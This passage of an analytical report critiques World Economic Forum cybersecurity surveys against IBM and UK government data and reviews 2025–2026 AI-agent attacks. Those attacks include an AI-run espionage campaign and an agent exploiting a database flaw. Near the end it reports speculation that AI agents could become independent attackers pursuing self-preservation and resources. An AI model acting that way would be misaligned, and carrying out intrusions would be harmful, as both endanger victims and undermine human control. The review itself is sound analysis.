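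The Forum favours giving AI agents high autonomy for low-risk, reversible actions and requiring human oversight for serious ones, even if that slows the response. But it can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. If an agent mistakenly blocks a business partner's address, staff can unblock it in seconds, but they cannot recover the orders lost in the meantime. A supervising agent may also be weak protection if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks, since both could make the same mistake.

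The Forum identifies three main risks from AI agents. Attackers could hijack them, errors could spread quickly between agents, and staff could deploy them without approval or clear responsibility for the results. The Forum calls for technical limits, accountability and controls on what each agent can access, but leaves the concrete measures to another of its reports, *AI Agents in Action*.

### The $1.9 million and 80 days

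In its 2026 paper, the World Economic Forum writes that organisations using AI extensively in security cut average breach costs by $1.9 million and breach times by about 80 days. These are the paper's best-known figures, but the Forum's press release, *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), gives the saving as "up to $1.9 million".

Both figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored, analysed and published it. Ponemon's researchers conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. They compared organisations by their use of "security AI and automation":

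| Use of AI and automation | Share of organisations | Average cost of a breach | Average time to identify and contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 32% | $3.62 million | 204 days |
| None | 28% | $5.52 million | 284 days |
| Difference | | $1.90 million | 80 days |

The Forum's paper is wrong to say "up to" $1.9 million, because the figure is the difference between two averages, not the most that an organisation could save. The paper also leaves out the word "automation", which can include ordinary software that follows fixed rules. The study does not show how much of the difference is due to AI.

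It also doesn't show that AI and automation caused the difference. IBM calls the relationship a "correlation", but it also writes that these tools "drive down" costs and, in its press release (IBM, 2025), that the organisations "saved" the money. Organisations that use AI extensively may also have larger budgets, more skilled staff and better-organised data, any of which could make a breach cheaper and shorter.

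IBM's other comparisons suggest that such overlaps matter. Breaches cost $1.57 million less at organisations with little or no shortage of security skills than at those with a severe one. The gap was $1.13 million for building security into software development and $0.92 million for tools that collect and analyse security data. Added to the $1.90 million for AI and automation, these gaps total $5.52 million, the entire average cost of a breach at an organisation using no AI or automation. The gaps cannot all be separate savings, because breaches at an organisation with all four advantages would then cost nothing.

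IBM also says that its sampling was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, that it left some possible explanations out of the analysis, and that it estimated some costs by extrapolation. Its breach costs exclude the price of the AI tools, so even a real reduction of $1.9 million would not be a net saving. On the other hand, the study covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it misses any benefit from attacks that AI prevented.

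The gap varies between countries and years. For the UK, IBM (2025) reported average costs of £3.11 million with extensive use and £3.78 million with none, and a time difference of 42 days. Only about 48 of the 600 organisations were British, so each average must come from few cases. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found a worldwide cost difference of $1.93 million, while the difference in time had fallen to about 65 days. A similar cost gap in a second year makes chance a less likely explanation, but better-funded security teams could have produced it in both years.

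## How the reports were received and how they compare with other evidence

### Press coverage and citations

*AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025* (2025), by the news site Axios, gave the percentages and the sample size of 321 people, but changed the meaning of two results. The Forum reported that 66% expected AI to have the biggest effect on cybersecurity. Axios presented this as organisations' views on their own "cybersecurity strategies", which was the subject of the 2023 question. The Forum also reported that 42% of organisations had suffered a successful social engineering attack, but Axios wrote that 42% had reported "an uptick" in such attacks.

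The Forum's own staff still repeat the figures as loosely as the report did. *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Akshay Joshi, who heads the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity. Joshi said in October 2026 that 87% of respondents identify AI-related vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk", although respondents had said only that the risk had grown. He found the fraud results more striking, with 73% of respondents saying that cyber-enabled fraud had personally affected them or someone in their network in 2025. But asking about a respondent's whole network produces high figures even when fraud is fairly rare. If each person had an independent 5% chance of being a victim in a year, a respondent with 25 contacts would have a 74% chance of answering yes.

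Outside contributors to the Forum's website also use its reports. The World Economic Forum's *How companies can quantify cyber resilience* (2026), by two employees of the data-security company Rubrik, cites the 2025 Outlook for the finding that 35% of small organisations consider their cyber resilience inadequate, "a sevenfold increase since 2022". That implies a starting share of 5%. If the baseline comes from the first edition, which had 79 responses from organisations of all sizes, it represents at most four respondents. The World Economic Forum's *Four ways organizations can collaborate on cyber resilience* (2026), by two researchers affiliated with MIT Sloan, links to a Forum publication for the claim that AI reduces attackers' costs and need for human intervention. Since the Forum published both articles, they are poor evidence of its influence elsewhere.

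### The Stack's criticism

The Stack reviewed the first edition in January 2022 and advised security professionals not to stay up late reading it. It counted 183 uses of "cyber" and 31 of "digital", but only two of "cloud" and none of "MFA" (multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in) or "segmentation" (dividing a network to contain an intruder). Word counts are a crude test of a report for executives, who do not configure networks. The Stack also mocked the report's advice that organisations should seek "a platform-based cybersecurity solution that stops known ransomware threats across all attack vectors", joking that it would buy 10,000 seats. This criticism is stronger, because the advice reads like advertising.

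The Stack also objected that the edition's four co-authors from Accenture had interviewed six of their Accenture colleagues. This complaint is more serious than the one about vocabulary, since interviews are meant to bring in views from outside the team.

It did find some things worth reading, such as the advice that business leaders should rehearse their response to an attack. It was most interested in a disagreement: 92% of business executives said that cyber resilience was part of their organisation's risk management, but only 55% of security leaders agreed. The gap is probably not due to chance, even in such a small survey. If the 79 respondents had been a random sample split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, less than half the observed gap of 37 points. But the two groups may have worked for different organisations, so some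 of the gap could reflect real differences between employers.

Later editions resolve only part of the criticism. They use a much larger sample and give more detail on screening. However, they give less detail on recruitment, and Accenture staff have become lead authors. The Forum's 2025 paper with Oxford covers some of the missing technical topics, including multi-factor authentication and network segmentation.

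### A random survey of British organisations

The UK government's yearly Cyber Security Breaches Survey is a better guide to how common attacks and precautions are, but it covers only the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissions it with the Home Office. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the wider population. The Office for Statistics Regulation recently examined the survey for the first time in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* and, according to DSIT, found the statistics clear and insightful.

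The British survey overlapped in time with the one for the 2026 Outlook, which makes the differences easier to interpret:

| | Outlook 2026 | UK survey, businesses only |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 804 people in 92 countries, non-random | 2,112 businesses, random and weighted |
| Dates | 25 August to 1 October 2025 | August to December 2025 |
| Phishing | 77% thought fraud and phishing had increased | 38% experienced it, with no significant change in a year |
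| Ransomware | 54% thought the risk had increased | 1% experienced it, down from 3% |
| Precautions with AI | 64% had a process for assessing AI tools before use | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its cyber risks |

Both results on phishing could be right. DSIT's figure is the share of businesses that experienced phishing at least once, so it would not change if the same businesses received ten times as many messages. Some people Ipsos interviewed believed that phishing had become more frequent and easier for attackers. Businesses can also report only the attacks they notice, and they may miss a well-written fake message. But 42% of businesses reported phishing two years earlier, so there is no sign in the British data that AI has brought it to more businesses. The two surveys have opposite results on ransomware, perhaps because the UK differs from other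 countries or because the Outlook's respondents were judging a general threat rather than their own experience.

Two reasonable measures of fraud can give very different figures. DSIT estimates that 3% of businesses were victims of fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack in the past 12 months. The 73% that Joshi cited covers a wider range of fraud and includes fraud against a respondent's acquaintances.

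The gap between the Outlook's 64% and the British survey's 24% on AI precautions supports the suspicion that the Outlook overstates good practice in the wider economy. The 24% covers only the 31% of British businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, so it amounts to about 7% of all businesses. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, because a business that is merely considering AI has less reason to have rules for it. Business size probably explains more of the gap. In the British survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, against 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 25% overall. A survey that mainly reached large organisations could therefore report three times the true national figure even if every respondent answered accurately.

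DSIT's headline figures do not separate attacks made with AI from other attacks. For those, the evidence comes mostly from investigators and government agencies.

### Attacks by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an account of an espionage campaign run largely by AI. The 2026 Outlook cites the case, but its survey had closed before the account appeared. PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* praised Anthropic for sharing what it had learned. Because outsiders depend on such disclosures, it is hard for them to tell how common these attacks are. The case does show that AI could already do most of the work in such a campaign. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still have to take part. The campaign does not contradict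 that forecast, but it comes close to the full automation the NCSC considered unlikely.

Some early criminal attempts to use AI were clumsy. In *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Axios described JadePuffer, an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued. But an analyst suspected that the AI had invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attacker had encrypted the victim's data in a way that made it unrecoverable even if the victim paid.

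The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by three of its officials on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack. The frameworks were designed for people who test an organisation's defences. Combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, they made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. The attackers exploited only weaknesses that were already known.

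In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) adds that the frameworks make a lot of noise, which helps defenders detect them. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier, but it thinks good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The security company CrowdStrike gave Johnson an example of how little skill an attacker may need. Someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it which services to attack or how to study the target. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a system handled database queries. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its account is consistent with the NCSC's.

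Neither journalist gives a number of incidents, so the size of the British rise is unclear. Three weeks before the post, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation of vulnerabilities rise in line with their discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, since attacks can increase markedly and still lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

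Japan has published actual counts of data breach reports. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094 reports, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. The average rose from about 7 reports a day through the end of September to 52 a day in October.

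The Japanese figures are better evidence of a surge in breaches than of a surge in AI attacks. Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead to reports from many of its customers, so reports may rise much faster than attacks. A later headline, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this may explain much of the rise in reports.

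The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These five cases are not a reliable guide to how often such attacks succeed, because victims are more likely to investigate an attack that did some damage.

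### Which expectations hold up

The 2026 evidence fits the 2024 Outlook's expectation that AI would amplify familiar attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. The NCSC also considers many recent attacks preventable, which seems to support the leaders at the Forum's November 2023 meeting who wanted boards to put security fundamentals ahead of emerging technology.

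The same evidence cannot test the 87% figure, because those respondents were judging weaknesses connected with AI systems, whereas the attackers in the NCSC's account used AI to exploit old weaknesses in ordinary systems. It also cannot test the fear of data leaks through generative AI, the top concern in the 2026 edition. It does make the fall in concern about attackers' use of AI, from 47% to 29%, look badly timed, although respondents could name only one greatest concern and may not have become less worried about attackers.

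The 2024 forecast that attackers would gain more than defenders covered a period that ended before this wave began. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, recently made a similar prediction for the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has yet measured which side gains more. Defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws very quickly, but Johnson mentions outages in the US that appear to result partly from so much patching.

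### The Forum's statements in late 2026 and the next edition

In September 2026, Joshi's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reported on a joint letter from Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies. The companies called for a defensive "surge" and warned that attacks would become "more widespread and sophisticated" within months. The NCSC's post two months later supports the prediction that attacks would become more widespread better than the prediction that they would become more sophisticated.

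Joshi went further in his October interview with Zorz, describing an "emerging possibility" that AI agents could act as independent attackers, seeking to preserve themselves and acquire resources. He said this compounded the concern behind the 87%, although the survey did not cover that possibility. In the attacks that the NCSC and CrowdStrike describe, people were still using the agents as tools. Even in the Argentine case, which involved very little instruction, a person chose the target.

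The survey for the 2027 edition will probably miss most of the autumn's attacks. It closed on 2 October 2026, only a few weeks into the rise that the NCSC observed and two days into October's surge of reports in Japan. If the Forum keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the results in January 2027. Many readers will have those attacks in mind by then, but most respondents will have answered before hearing of them.
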